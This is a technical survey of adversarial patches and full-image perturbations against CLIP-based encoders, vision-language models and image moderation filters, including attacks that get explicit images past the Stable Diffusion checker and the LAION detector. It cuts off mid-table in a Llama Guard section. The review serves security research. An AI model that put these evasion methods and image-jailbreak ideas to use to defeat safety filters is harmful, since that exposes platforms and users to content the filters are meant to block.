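maximise over x′: E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x′)) ], subject to E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and y the class the attacker wants. T is a probability distribution over changes such as rotations, rescalings and shifts in brightness, and t is one change drawn from it. The condition on the right keeps the average visible difference d below a limit ε. An adversarial patch doesn't need that condition, because its pixels may take any value. The universal patch objective in the previous section uses the same idea but also averages over images.

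Suppose, for example, that a filter resizes half of all images and leaves the rest unchanged. Patch A gives the target class a probability of 0.95 on unchanged images and 0.05 on resized ones. Patch B gives it 0.70 on both. An attacker who optimises only for unchanged images would choose A. Expectation over transformation averages the log-probability across both cases, which gives −1.52 for A and −0.36 for B, so it selects B. Because the logarithm heavily penalises near-total failure, the method favours patches that work fairly well under every change over patches that work very well under only one.

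As with the universal patch, each optimisation step averages gradients over a random sample, here of transformations. Many of these transformations have the form t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A moves or blends pixels and b adds brightness. If g is the gradient at the transformed image, the gradient at the original pixels is Aᵀg. When A blends a block of 25 pixels into one, Aᵀ gives all 25 the same share of the gradient, which therefore adds no detail inside the block. Over a range of scales, this favours coarse shapes, which survive shrinking.

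Athalye and colleagues tried the method on Inception-v3, a conventional classifier, with changes spread over the whole image or object instead of a patch. They altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen class, and tested each one under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's class 96.4% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues found that making an adversarial image robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires changing the image more. The method also doesn't guarantee robustness to transformations outside the chosen range. An attacker who doesn't know how a service prepares its images has to guess the range, and choosing a wide one makes the optimisation harder.

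### From a file to a photograph

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with optimised surfaces and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2, and the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10. The researchers had included random colour errors among the transformations because the printer reproduced colours inaccurately.

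Printed patches have worked less well against software the attacker hasn't seen. Brown and colleagues tested their "toaster" sticker on Demitasse, an object-recognition phone app, and it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They hadn't optimised the colours for printing.

The most relevant physical test used a version of CLIP adapted to infrared images. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, April 2026) describes a universal patch made of curved lines. The researchers optimised its shape over simulated camera conditions and folds in clothing, using the encoder's embeddings but not its gradients. They counted an attack as successful if CLIP, choosing among 80 categories, labelled a person as anything else. The patch succeeded on 94.33% of the 300 images they digitally pasted it into.

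They then built the same design from cold packs, attached it to a person's clothing and filmed it with an infrared camera. Success fell to 70.76% of frames indoors, at distances of 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and 73.96% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. The drop of more than 20 points indicates how much a digital result can overstate a physical one. The physical rates are themselves based on little independent evidence, because the frames came from videos of about a minute and a half per scene and neighbouring frames look alike.

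### Does it matter where the patch goes?

How much a patch's position affects its success depends on the network. Gu and colleagues measured success at every token position and found that it was similar everywhere on their transformers but highest near the centre on the convolutional ResNets. The ResNet pattern persisted on photographs with the main object in a corner, so it came from the network's design rather than from where photographers put their subjects.

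For CLIP, the clearest comparison of position with optimisation comes from *InfraPatch*, published in September 2026. Hu, Lu and colleagues used 300 ordinary photographs that software had converted into infrared-style images. With white-box access to an infrared-adapted CLIP, they made a separate greyscale patch for each image, covering about 5% of it. They designed every patch to make CLIP label the image "giraffe", and none of the photographs came from that category. They counted only the 165 images that CLIP had labelled correctly without a patch.

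| Patch on CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images labelled "giraffe" |
|---|---|
| Unoptimised, random position | 0% |
| Unoptimised, centre | 0% |
| Optimised, random position | 88.48% |
| Optimised, searched position | 95.15% |

The search briefly tried a few random positions and continued with the most promising. This added 6.67 percentage points to the success rate, or about 11 of the 165 images, while optimising the pixels accounted for the other 88 successes. The search was also allowed up to 13% more optimisation steps, which may explain some of those 11. Position mattered a little more on BLIP-2, a captioning model, where the search raised success from 75.67% to 86.00%. On LLaVA-1.5 the search made no real difference, because random positions already succeeded 99.88% of the time.

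The 0% rows show only that a plain greyscale patch never made CLIP answer "giraffe", which is unsurprising. The patch may still have changed CLIP's answers in other ways. Hu, Lu and colleagues used one target and synthetic images, without expectation over transformation, and they didn't print or rephotograph anything. They also didn't test a universal patch, a model they couldn't inspect or a moderation filter.

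In *InfraQR* (July 2026), Li, Han and colleagues moved the patch off the object to the border of the image. The patch, a 37 by 37 pixel pattern resembling a QR code, covered 2.7% of each 224 by 224 image. They chose its position by sliding a grey square along the edges to find where it most reduced the image's similarity to its correct label. They then optimised a separate pattern for each image, using white-box access to the encoder. On 300 infrared images, the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP fell from 98.67% to 0.70%. EVA-CLIP, a larger related model, was still 62.40% accurate.

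Three older infrared patch designs, placed at the same spots, left OpenAI's CLIP with at least 86.85% accuracy, which again suggests that a patch's optimised content matters far more than its location. The damage was milder in a complete vision-language model. When LLaVA-1.5 captioned images altered with the newer pattern, its captions scored 77 out of 100 for consistency with those it gave the unaltered images, compared with 82 to 86 for the older designs. Li and colleagues do not claim that their pattern would survive printing or display on a screen.

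Placing a patch at the edge of an image would suit someone trying to evade moderation, because it leaves the picture's content uncovered, but cropping removes the edges first.

### How large a patch has to be

In *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024) compared universal patches of several sizes and shapes on ordinary colour photographs. They optimised the patches with white-box access to CLIP encoders and pasted them in before the usual preprocessing, so the patches had to survive resizing. The table gives the share of non-cake photographs that a ViT-B/16 encoder labelled "cake".

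| What went into the photograph | Labelled "cake" |
|---|---|
| Optimised patch, 32 × 32 pixels | 48.5% |
| Optimised patch, 64 × 64 pixels | 81.1% |
| Picture of a real cake, 64 × 64 pixels | 17.5% |
| Optimised frame, 2 pixels wide | 24.8% |
| Optimised frame, 4 pixels wide | 92.3% |
| Plain written label covering 10% of the image | 18.6% |
| Plain written label covering 60% of the image | 83.4% |

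The picture of a real cake is a much stronger control than InfraPatch's grey squares, and the optimised patch of the same size still beat it by more than 60 points. The written labels, which are simple edits, had to cover most of the image to match a modest patch. The frame did best, although centrally cropping a wide photograph would cut off two of the frame's sides.

Beyond a certain size, enlarging a patch raises its success rate only slightly. In the InfraPatch tests, patches covering about 3%, 5% and 7% of the image succeeded against CLIP in 92.73%, 95.15% and 96.97% of cases, respectively. The patches could be this small partly because each had to work on only one image, in one fixed place.

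*CaptionFool* (Parekh, March 2026) used even less area for a universal attack on BLIP, an open captioning model, with white-box access. The attack altered 7 of the image's 577 tokens, about 1.2% of the picture, at positions that tended to receive the most attention across a batch of images. Parekh optimised the changes on 20 photographs and tested them on 50 others. BLIP produced the chosen caption in 94% to 96% of cases, averaged over three groups of target words. With only three altered tokens, the averages dropped to between 46% and 61%.

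A variant that scattered its changes over the whole image had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels for comparable success, so concentrating the changes clearly helped. But the results cover one model, and each rate for a single word is based on 50 images.

Parekh also presents CaptionFool as a way to evade content moderation. The attack can make BLIP describe a harmless photograph with an offensive slang term that a list of banned words might not include. The filter it would evade checks captions, not images. Parekh didn't test either kind of filter, so CaptionFool is no evidence that a patch can get a forbidden image accepted.

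### What a person sees

Effective patches are usually easy to see. When Gu and colleagues limited their single-token patches to changes too faint for people to notice, the success rate on DeiT-tiny fell from 63.3% to 11.2%. Many of Iablochnikov and Rogachev's patches contained readable fragments of the target's name, which the optimisation produced because CLIP responds to writing.

Attackers can disguise a patch instead of hiding it. Brown and colleagues kept theirs close to a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and it retained much of its power over conventional classifiers. *TRAP* (2026), which is about attacks on models that control robots, uses CLIP itself for the disguise. It adds a penalty

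L = 1 − z_δ · z_p

where z_δ is the patch's normalised embedding and z_p that of a phrase such as "a realistic flower". Reducing the penalty pulls the patch towards the phrase, and the resulting patches have recognisable flower-like or tree-like textures. A viewer might take such a patch for decoration, but would still see it.

Hu, Dong and colleagues tested an infrared patch worn under a jacket, which hid it from passers-by but not from the infrared camera. A patch in an uploaded image can't be hidden this way, because the reviewer sees the same file that the encoder processes.

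How much a patch's visibility matters depends on whether a person sees the image. Brown and colleagues pointed out that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that people who notice a patch may mistake it for art. In moderation, however, a reviewer can recognise the forbidden content without understanding the patch, because the rest of the picture is unchanged. A conspicuous patch has little disadvantage for the uploader when software alone makes the decision. Where users can report images or staff check samples, it gives people a reason to look more closely.

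## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

Companies that run commercial filters rarely publish their models' weights, so an attacker who wants to use gradients has to build the patch on a public encoder and hope it transfers to the target. The attacker can instead submit many altered images to the target and use its outputs to work out which changes help. Researchers have studied transfer far more, but their largest tests used full-image perturbations, so the most often quoted success rates don't come from patch attacks.

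### Reasons for and against transfer

Transfer is easiest to explain when the target contains the surrogate. LLaVA and LAION's detector both use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so a patch that shifts this encoder's embedding changes the input to the later stages of both systems, although those stages may respond differently.

Separately trained encoders can also represent images in similar ways, since many of them learn from similar collections of web images and captions. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, worked out what such similarity would imply for patches on models that control robots. Let f_s(x) be the surrogate's features for image x and f_t(x) the target's. They assume that

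f_t(x) = A · f_s(x) + e(x)

where A is a fixed matrix and e(x) is whatever A fails to capture. If a patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δs, the target's shift Δt then satisfies

‖Δt‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δs‖ − ε

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector, and ε limits how much the patch can change e(x). If σ_min(A) is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, a shift of 1 in the surrogate guarantees a shift of at least 0.3 in the target. The assumption holds only partly in practice, since a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. The bound covers only the size of the shift, not its direction.

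Lu and colleagues then built universal patches on OpenVLA-7B, an open robot control model, and tested them on a descendant of it that other researchers had fine-tuned. Without a patch, the descendant completed 98.25% of its simulated tasks. A patch built on a version of OpenVLA-7B fine-tuned on some of the same tasks cut this to 5.75%. A patch built on a model trained on recordings of real robots, which were less similar to the descendant's training data, cut it only to 40.25%.

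The success of attacks on image classifiers also depends on the surrogate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing full-image attack on a range of ImageNet classifiers. The attack made the targets choose the attacker's class for 65.3% of images on average when it was built on a ResNet-50 that had also been trained on ImageNet, but only 11.2% when it was built on CLIP. The two surrogates differ in architecture as well as training data, so data may not explain the whole drop.

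Architecture itself affects whether an attack transfers. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *X-Transfer Attacks* that full-image perturbations built on convolutional versions of CLIP did poorly against vision transformers, while those built on transformers carried over to convolutional networks. The attacker also can't see how the filter resizes and crops images, which adds to the uncertainty about whether an attack will work.

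### AdvCLIP and systems that reuse an encoder

In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early universal patch for attacking CLIP and tasks built on it. The patch covered about 3% of the image, in the bottom right corner. They trained a generator network to produce a patch that moved each image's embedding away from the embeddings of the original image and its caption. This alone gave poor results, so they added a loss term that changed which images lay close together in the embedding space.

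The attacker in this study has the target's exact encoder but has never seen the classifier or search tool built on it. Zhou and colleagues call this setting "quasi-black-box", which is grey-box in this report's terms. The patch must transfer to a new task and new images, but not to a new encoder.

They tested classifiers built on five versions of CLIP. The classifier using ViT-B/16 got 99.7% of ImageNet photographs with the patch wrong, against 89.9% for ViT-L/14 and 60.4% for ResNet-101. The gaps were wider on STL-10, a simpler set with ten categories, where the error rates were 98.0%, 52.7% and 17.8%. In a search task that matched images to text, the patch lowered the accuracy score for ViT-B/16 by 66 points, while a patch made with Brown and colleagues' 2017 method lowered it by 15.

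LAION's detector has the same design as these targets, so AdvCLIP is more relevant to moderation than most studies of encoders alone. But "wrong" here means any of the 999 incorrect ImageNet categories, whereas a patch that evades a detector must make it classify an explicit image as one specific category, "safe".

### Patches on an encoder they weren't built for

Iablochnikov and Rogachev also tested their universal patches on encoders that they had not used to optimise them. They built 64 by 64 pixel patches on ViT-B/16 and pasted them into photographs of things other than the attacker's target. The table gives the share of photographs that received the target label.

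| Encoder | "Cake" patch | Picture of a real cake | "Homer Simpson" patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (the surrogate) | 81.1% | 17.5% | 84.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 39.4% | 17.1% | 65.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.7% | 15.1% | 35.0% |

The cake patch was half as successful on a larger CLIP model. On SigLIP it did only slightly better than an ordinary picture of a cake, which requires no optimisation. The Homer Simpson patch transferred better, but it was not compared with an ordinary picture of Homer Simpson. Many of these patches contain readable fragments of the target's name, which may explain some of the transfer.

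The study also reports how often the target label was among an encoder's five highest-ranked labels, and these rates are much higher. On SigLIP, the cake patch reached 88.7%, but the picture of a real cake reached 88.2%, so nearly all of the patch's apparent success comes from showing the encoder something like a cake.

Transfer was even weaker in the other direction, from ViT-L/14 to the smaller ViT-B/16. Averaged over six target labels, the patches succeeded on 68.5% of photographs with ViT-L/14, the encoder they were built on, and 12.8% with ViT-B/16. Randomly cropping and resizing the patch during optimisation raised the success rate on ViT-B/16 to 23.2% but lowered it on ViT-L/14 to 48.4%. A patch optimised without such variation probably relies on details that are very effective on one encoder but have little effect on others.

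### X-Transfer and the value of many surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the target's encoder can optimise a perturbation against many surrogate encoders at once. This takes a lot of computation, because every step needs a gradient from every surrogate. Huang and colleagues reduced the computation by using only a few surrogates at each step, favouring those that the current perturbation fooled least. They tested the resulting perturbations on nine encoders that weren't among the surrogates, including OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a version of SigLIP and several larger models.

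The paper's main experiments used a universal full-image perturbation, and an appendix repeats them with what the paper calls an adversarial patch. Attack success is the proportional loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table gives averages over the nine encoders and eight sets of images.

| Surrogates available | Full-image perturbation | "Patch" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | not reported |
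| 16 | 69.2% | 49.9% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 55.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 96.0% |

The 96.0% looks like the strongest evidence anywhere that patches transfer, but it probably isn't. Huang and colleagues didn't fix the patch's size or shape. The optimisation chose the mask too, and a penalty discouraged large ones:

minimise over m and p: L(x′) + α · ‖m‖₁ + a smoothness term

Here L is low when the attack succeeds, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the patch could be partly transparent. The weight α was only a third as large with 64 surrogates as with 16, so the patch could grow more easily in the same test where success jumped. The paper doesn't report the area of any patch.

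The individual scores also suggest a very large patch. With the 64-surrogate version, the encoders lost 88.6% and 89.7% of their accuracy on the two ten-category sets and 99.9% on ImageNet. An encoder would score about the same if it gave every picture the same answer or if the photographs were completely covered. The results with 16 and 32 surrogates are more believable as patch results, and in those tests the patches were less effective than the full-image perturbations.

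The same paper retested AdvCLIP, which lowered accuracy by only about 3% on average. That low score may reflect a change of set-up as much as a failure to transfer. The nine encoders include the ViT-B/16 on which one of the AdvCLIP attacks was built. Unless the retest left that encoder out, it alone would have brought the ImageNet average to about 10% if the attack had worked as well as Zhou and colleagues reported, but the average was 2.5%. The tests also differed in method, as Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on each encoder, while the retest used text labels.

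The full-image results are more solid. With 64 surrogates, the perturbation also reduced caption quality in complete vision-language models, by 64.1% for BLIP-2 and 29.6% for LLaVA on the same set of photographs. LLaVA's loss is much smaller than the bare encoders' average loss of accuracy, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

### UnivIntruder and commercial services

Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach, using a single public CLIP model as the surrogate. Their attack, UnivIntruder, is also a universal full-image perturbation. During optimisation, it pastes random rectangles over images to make the perturbation more robust, but the finished attack contains no patch.

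The attack compares changes in embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. With φ for the image encoder and ψ for the text encoder, it uses

d_image = φ(x + δ) − φ(x)
d_text = ψ(target label) − ψ(original label)

and raises the cosine similarity between the two differences, relative to the same score for every competing label. Subtracting φ(x) removes much of what is peculiar to the images used for the optimisation. On the ImageNet classifiers where the older attack had managed 11.2% from a CLIP surrogate, UnivIntruder reached 69.7%.

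That success depends heavily on the method. Without the random transformations, the success rate on four families of ImageNet classifiers fell to between 0.4% and 11.5%. Without the competing labels, it was 14% to 25%. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP as the surrogate lowered the overall average from 69.7% to 51.5%. An early failure to transfer from CLIP may therefore be due more to the attack than to the target, and this applies to patches too.

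Xu and colleagues also submitted 100 altered photographs to each of several commercial services, with "hen" as the target. For image search they report success rates of 53% on Google, 68% on Taobao, 79% on JD and 84% on Baidu. These rates include results that only resembled a hen or came from a similar category. The rate for hens alone was still above 40% on every service.

For vision-language models, the researchers asked for a short description and counted an answer as a success if it named a hen, even if it also named the photograph's real subject. This is a reasonable test of confusion but a poor guide to whether an attack would get past moderation, since a filter that detects the forbidden content can block the image whatever else it detects. The right-hand column below gives rates recalculated from their detailed results, counting only answers that left out the real subject.

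| Model | Success as reported | Real subject left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 20% |

The 20% figure for GPT-4o is of some interest here because OpenAI says it built omni-moderation on that model. In another 24% of cases, GPT-4o named both subjects and described the hen as an unnatural overlay. But the photographs were harmless, and the models were asked only to describe them, not to apply a content policy. All three models have since been replaced by their makers.

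### Working from the target's answers

In a query-based attack, the attacker makes small random changes to an image, submits each version to the model, and keeps the changes that move the answer toward the one they want. This requires no surrogate. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to small regions of an image. "Hard-label" means that the attacker sees only the model's final answer, without probabilities.

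Their method, HardPatch, divides the image into 49 rectangles and blacks out each in turn to find where a change affects the answer most. It then puts noise in the most sensitive one and improves the noise step by step. With δ for the current noise and Δ_1 to Δ_K for random trial changes, a step is

g = (1/K) · Σ_k s_k · Δ_k
δ_new = δ + g / ‖g‖

where s_k is 1 if trial k brought the answer closer to the attacker's chosen text and 0 if it didn't. Each helpful trial points partly in the right direction and partly at random. Averaging many of them cancels much of the random part, which leaves a rough estimate of the gradient. If the first rectangle isn't enough, the method adds others, up to four in total, or about 8% of the image.

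Limiting the changes to a few regions leaves fewer pixels to search. In tests by Ai and colleagues, adding noise to the whole image took about twice as many queries and scored lower. Most of their experiments also limited how far each pixel could change, so HardPatch combines features of a patch and a faint perturbation.

The scores measure how similar the model's answer was to the attacker's text, usually "Unknown", not the share of images on which the attack succeeded. BLIP-2's ordinary classification answers on one set of photographs already scored 0.409, and the attack raised this to 0.862. The averages for two commercial models, 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5, were below the paper's own threshold of 0.8 for a successful targeted attack.

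Ai and colleagues report that their attack takes about 150 queries per image, and elsewhere give a range of 100 to 300. These figures are hard to reconcile with the method they describe. Under their stated settings, ranking the rectangles and making a single update would take about 250 queries. The published algorithm makes 100 updates before it checks whether the attack has worked, which would take roughly 20,000 queries. They may have used settings that require fewer queries for the comparison, but they don't say so.

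A query count in the thousands would fit earlier work better. Xu and colleagues cite 10,000 to 50,000 queries as typical for forcing a chosen label on an image classifier that returns only labels. In their test on a ResNet-50, an existing query attack needed 10,522 queries on average, and starting it from the UnivIntruder perturbation cut that to 2,350. Transfer alone needs no queries to build the attack, and an attacker can optimise a universal perturbation or patch once and reuse it on many images. HardPatch normally starts again for each image, and a universal version needed more queries and scored lower.

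Querying a moderation system is even harder, because each query would require submitting another copy of the forbidden image, and an operator can limit or investigate an account that sends thousands of near-identical pictures. HardPatch also depends on free-text answers, which can move a little closer to the target with each step. A filter that replies only "allowed" or "not allowed" would give the same reply to most of the trial changes, so the attack would have little useful information to average.

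### Why jailbreaks and misrecognition differ

Misrecognition attacks such as UnivIntruder and X-Transfer have carried over to many models, while image jailbreaks have mostly failed to do so. An image jailbreak is a picture optimised to make a vision-language model ignore its safety training and comply with harmful requests. To work on another model, it has to control what the language model writes, which also depends on that model's own training. A misrecognition attack only has to change what the model takes the picture to show, and encoders trained on similar data interpret pictures in similar ways.

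In X-Transfer, Huang and colleagues made full-image perturbations for particular target sentences. When the sentence described a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA reported a shark flying over a city. When it was a threat to destroy all of someone's belongings, LLaVA described a cityscape with luggage and bags, which kept the subject matter but not the threat. Across ten target sentences and four models, the captions' word-for-word overlap with the target averaged only 11 to 18 on a scale of 100, even with 64 surrogates.

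Evading moderation is closer to causing misrecognition than to jailbreaking a model, because the attacker only needs the filter to overlook something. The poor record of image jailbreaks therefore offers little reassurance to someone running a filter.

### How strong the case is for patches

The evidence that patches transfer is moderate between closely related models and weak beyond them. The robot results are strong, but the target model was derived from the surrogate. Iablochnikov and Rogachev's test is the clearest on separately trained encoders, though it covers few labels. It found that attack success dropped steeply from one CLIP model to another. None of these studies tried a patch on a moderation filter.

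Full-image attacks show that CLIP-style encoders share weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without inspecting the target model. A patch might exploit them too, but the full-image results don't establish this. A patch can change only one region of the image, although it can use any colours there. Nobody has yet tested patches of a fixed area on a wide range of unseen encoders to measure whether the unrestricted colours compensate for this limit.

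## Tests on open moderation filters

In a 2025 test, Yan and colleagues used one universal patch to get about 96% of unsafe generated images past the Stable Diffusion safety checker, which relies on CLIP's image encoder. Their test of this method, called U3-Attack, is the most direct evidence that a patch can defeat a CLIP-based moderation filter. Most other tests on open filters altered the whole image, so they show how fragile the filters are but not whether a patch alone could defeat them.

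### A patch against the Stable Diffusion checker

The test used an image editor that runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A user supplies a picture, marks a region and describes what should appear there. The editor redraws that region, and the safety checker then screens the result. The patch covered 6% of the picture, in a corner outside the redrawn region, so it was still there when the checker screened the picture.

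Yan and colleagues optimised the patch with white-box access to the checker, then tested it on 61 new pictures, each paired with a request for content that the checker should block. The editor made four images for each request. The headline success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the four images passed the checker and was still unsafe according to automated detectors.

That is more generous than counting individual images. The share of individual images that succeeded can also be calculated from the published figures, by averaging the shares of requests with at least one, two, three and four successes. The table below shows both rates.

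The main comparison method is *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). Its image attack adds a faint perturbation across the whole image and needs access to the internals of both the generator and the checker. SneakyPrompt, an older method, rewords the request by trial and error without changing the image.

| Attack | Alteration | Requests with at least one success | Individual images |
|---|---|---|---|
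| U3-Attack | One universal patch | 98.4% | 95.9% |
| U3-Attack | A separate patch for each picture | 88.5% | 79.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Full-image perturbation | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| SneakyPrompt | Words of the request | 59.0% | 45.5% |

U3-Attack and MMA-Diffusion both minimise the same quantity:

J = Σ_k 1[cos(φ(x′), c_k) > t_k] · cos(φ(x′), c_k)

Here x′ is the image that the checker judges, and c_k and t_k are the vector and threshold for concept k. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the concept's score is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. If an image has two scores above a threshold of 0.19, say 0.24 and 0.23, J is 0.47, and lowering only the first below the threshold still leaves J at 0.23. J reaches zero only when no score is above its threshold, which is also when the checker passes the image. The attack therefore targets the filter's decision, whereas many attacks on bare encoders only try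 to move the embedding.

Yan and colleagues say the patch outperformed MMA-Diffusion because the patch could use any pixel values. MMA-Diffusion was limited to faint changes, so the comparison doesn't show that a patch would beat a stronger full-image perturbation.

The universal patch also did better than patches made for individual pictures, which is surprising because a universal patch has to work on many pictures. Yan and colleagues say this happens because a patch made for one picture overfits to it.

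A random, unoptimised patch succeeded on only 4 of the 61 requests (6.6%). An early version of the optimised patch reached only 13.1%, apparently because the editor slightly distorted it, while the finished version reached 95.1% in the same comparison. Position hardly mattered, since the best and worst corners differed by only two requests. Shrinking the patch from 6% to 4% of the picture had a larger effect, lowering the success rate from 98.4% to 86.9%.

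The checker judged generated images in this test, not user uploads. Uploads might be easier to attack because they don't pass through a generator. But a website may resize, crop or compress them, and the early patch's failure shows how much a slight distortion can matter. Yan and colleagues give no success rate for uploads. Their result also covers only sexual content, the one kind the checker looks for.

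### Other checkers and a commercial editor

Yan and colleagues also tried the patch on two checkers that they hadn't used to optimise it, Q16 and a research classifier called MultiHeaded.

| Checker | Universal patch: requests | Universal patch: individual images | MMA-Diffusion: individual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 54.1% | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| Q16 | 36.1% | 17.6% | 10.7% |

The patch transferred but lost most of its effectiveness. The 54.1% figure is based on 61 requests, so its margin of error is about ±12 percentage points.

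According to Qu and colleagues, all three checkers, including the Stable Diffusion one, extract their image features with CLIP and differ in how they turn those features into a decision. Yan and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe the other two as entirely dissimilar in architecture to the Stable Diffusion one. The test is good evidence that the patch transfers between CLIP-based filters, but it doesn't show that the patch would work on a filter with an unrelated encoder.

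In the paper's test on Runway's online image editor, a commercial service that screens both the request and the finished image, the attack combined the patch with altered words. The paper reports that the attack succeeded on 33% to 39% of the 61 requests, depending on which of three automated detectors judged the results. A request again counted as a success if at least one of its four images succeeded.

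Yan and colleagues describe this as a fourfold improvement on MMA-Diffusion, which by their figures succeeded on about five to seven requests. The gain was about fourfold when measured with two of the detectors and closer to threefold with the third. Both attacks also changed the wording, so these numbers don't show how much the patch contributed or whether it would have worked alone.

The paper's results for three commercial image generators are sometimes higher, reaching 70.6% on Leonardo.Ai, but those attacks changed only the words, so they are not evidence about patches.

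### An attack without knowledge of the checker

In *Mirage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a full-image perturbation against checkers whose internals the attacker doesn't know. They built it on public CLIP encoders and added it to a harmless picture, which an image generator then used as a visual prompt. The perturbation steers the generator towards unsafe content that the attacker specifies in words or with a reference picture. The attacker can then refine the perturbation using only the checker's decisions to accept or reject the output.

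The table gives the share of attacks that got past each checker when the generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first figure in each pair is for the attack without feedback from the checker, and the second is for the attack with feedback.

| Checker | Target specified in words | Target specified by a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 63.0%, then 100% | 7.5%, then 80.0% |
| Vision-transformer classifier | 40.0%, then 90.0% | 0.5%, then 18.5% |
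| NudeNet | 39.0%, then 96.0% | 1.5%, then 43.5% |

Feedback made the attacks much more effective, and successful attacks needed fewer than ten queries on average. Some of the improvement may come from having several attempts instead of one. This comparison doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of refining the perturbation.

In Mirage, the checker judges a new image from the generator, which doesn't contain the perturbation, whereas U3-Attack's patch is in the picture being checked. A pass can therefore mean that the checker missed unsafe content or that the output was milder than the attacker wanted. Shi and colleagues tried to rule out the second possibility by requiring a minimum CLIP similarity between the output and the target. With another generator, Kandinsky 2.2, every attack with a target specified in words got past the Stable Diffusion checker, but only 51% also met this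 requirement. Because Mirage tests a generator and a checker together, it provides little evidence about whether someone could alter an existing forbidden picture so that it passes a checker when uploaded.

### The LAION detector

The LAION detector is closer to upload moderation because it judges existing images. Croce and colleagues attacked it with full-image perturbations that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They measured how often the detector still classified safe and explicit images correctly.

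| Attack on the LAION detector | Accuracy on explicit images | Accuracy on safe images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Grey-box | 28.2% | 13.1% |
| White-box | 0% | 0% |

In the white-box attack, Croce and colleagues used gradients from the whole detector, including the small classifier on top of CLIP, and every explicit image passed as safe. In the grey-box attack, they knew only the encoder, so they moved each explicit image's embedding towards the embeddings of a few safe images. They assumed that the unknown classifier would accept any image whose CLIP embedding was close to those of safe images.

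After the attack, the detector missed about 72% of the explicit images it had previously caught. LAION's encoder is public, so hiding only the classifier would give limited protection. Still, the attack failed on the other 28% or so, which shows that the decision boundary matters as well as the encoder.

Croce and colleagues also tested a detector that gives an image the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, its accuracy on explicit images fell from 99.4% to 4.2%, even though the attacker hadn't seen the collection. This detector probably did worse because moving an embedding towards safe images exploits its decision rule almost directly. (The same study tested encoders trained to resist such attacks, which belong with the defences.)

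The 0% result shows that the detector has almost no resistance to a white-box full-image perturbation, but it does not show how large a patch would have to be, or whether a patch would work without hiding the explicit content.

### Seven open classifiers under the same attacks

UnsafeBench, by Qu and colleagues, tests several moderation classifiers under the same limits. For each classifier, the researchers repeatedly sampled 500 images that it had labelled correctly and added full-image perturbations that changed each colour value by at most about 1% of its range. All the attacks except random noise used the classifier's own gradients. FGSM takes one gradient step, PGD takes many, and DeepFool searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. The table shows how many real-world images each classifier still labelled correctly.

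| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| LAION detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |

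The worst result in each row is a better guide to what a white-box attacker could do than the average Qu and colleagues use to summarise it. The LAION detector's average of 50.7% makes it look moderately robust, even though it gave almost no correct answers under PGD. The average also includes random noise, which no attacker would choose. Judged by their worst results, all five small classifiers fail, including NudeNet, which doesn't use CLIP.

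The two vision-language models did better, although DeepFool still defeated InstructBLIP on most images. An attack on these models has to change a written answer, which is harder to optimise for than changing a small classifier's single score. Their higher accuracy may therefore partly reflect the limits of the attacks.

PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues fine-tuned for moderation, kept 92.6% accuracy under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool on their own test images. That is a large improvement, and a surprising one because their account of the training mentions no adversarial images. Here too, a stronger attack designed for this model might find weaknesses that the standard ones missed.

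### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision is an open vision-language model built for moderation. It takes a conversation that includes an image and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with any rules that the conversation breaks. It can classify either the user's prompt (the image and its accompanying text) or a chatbot's reply.

In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) tested both tasks on 100 harmful conversations, using white-box perturbations of the full image. The percentages are the share of conversations that the model wrongly classified as safe.

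| Largest change to a colour value (scale 0 to 255) | Judging the prompt | Judging the reply |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
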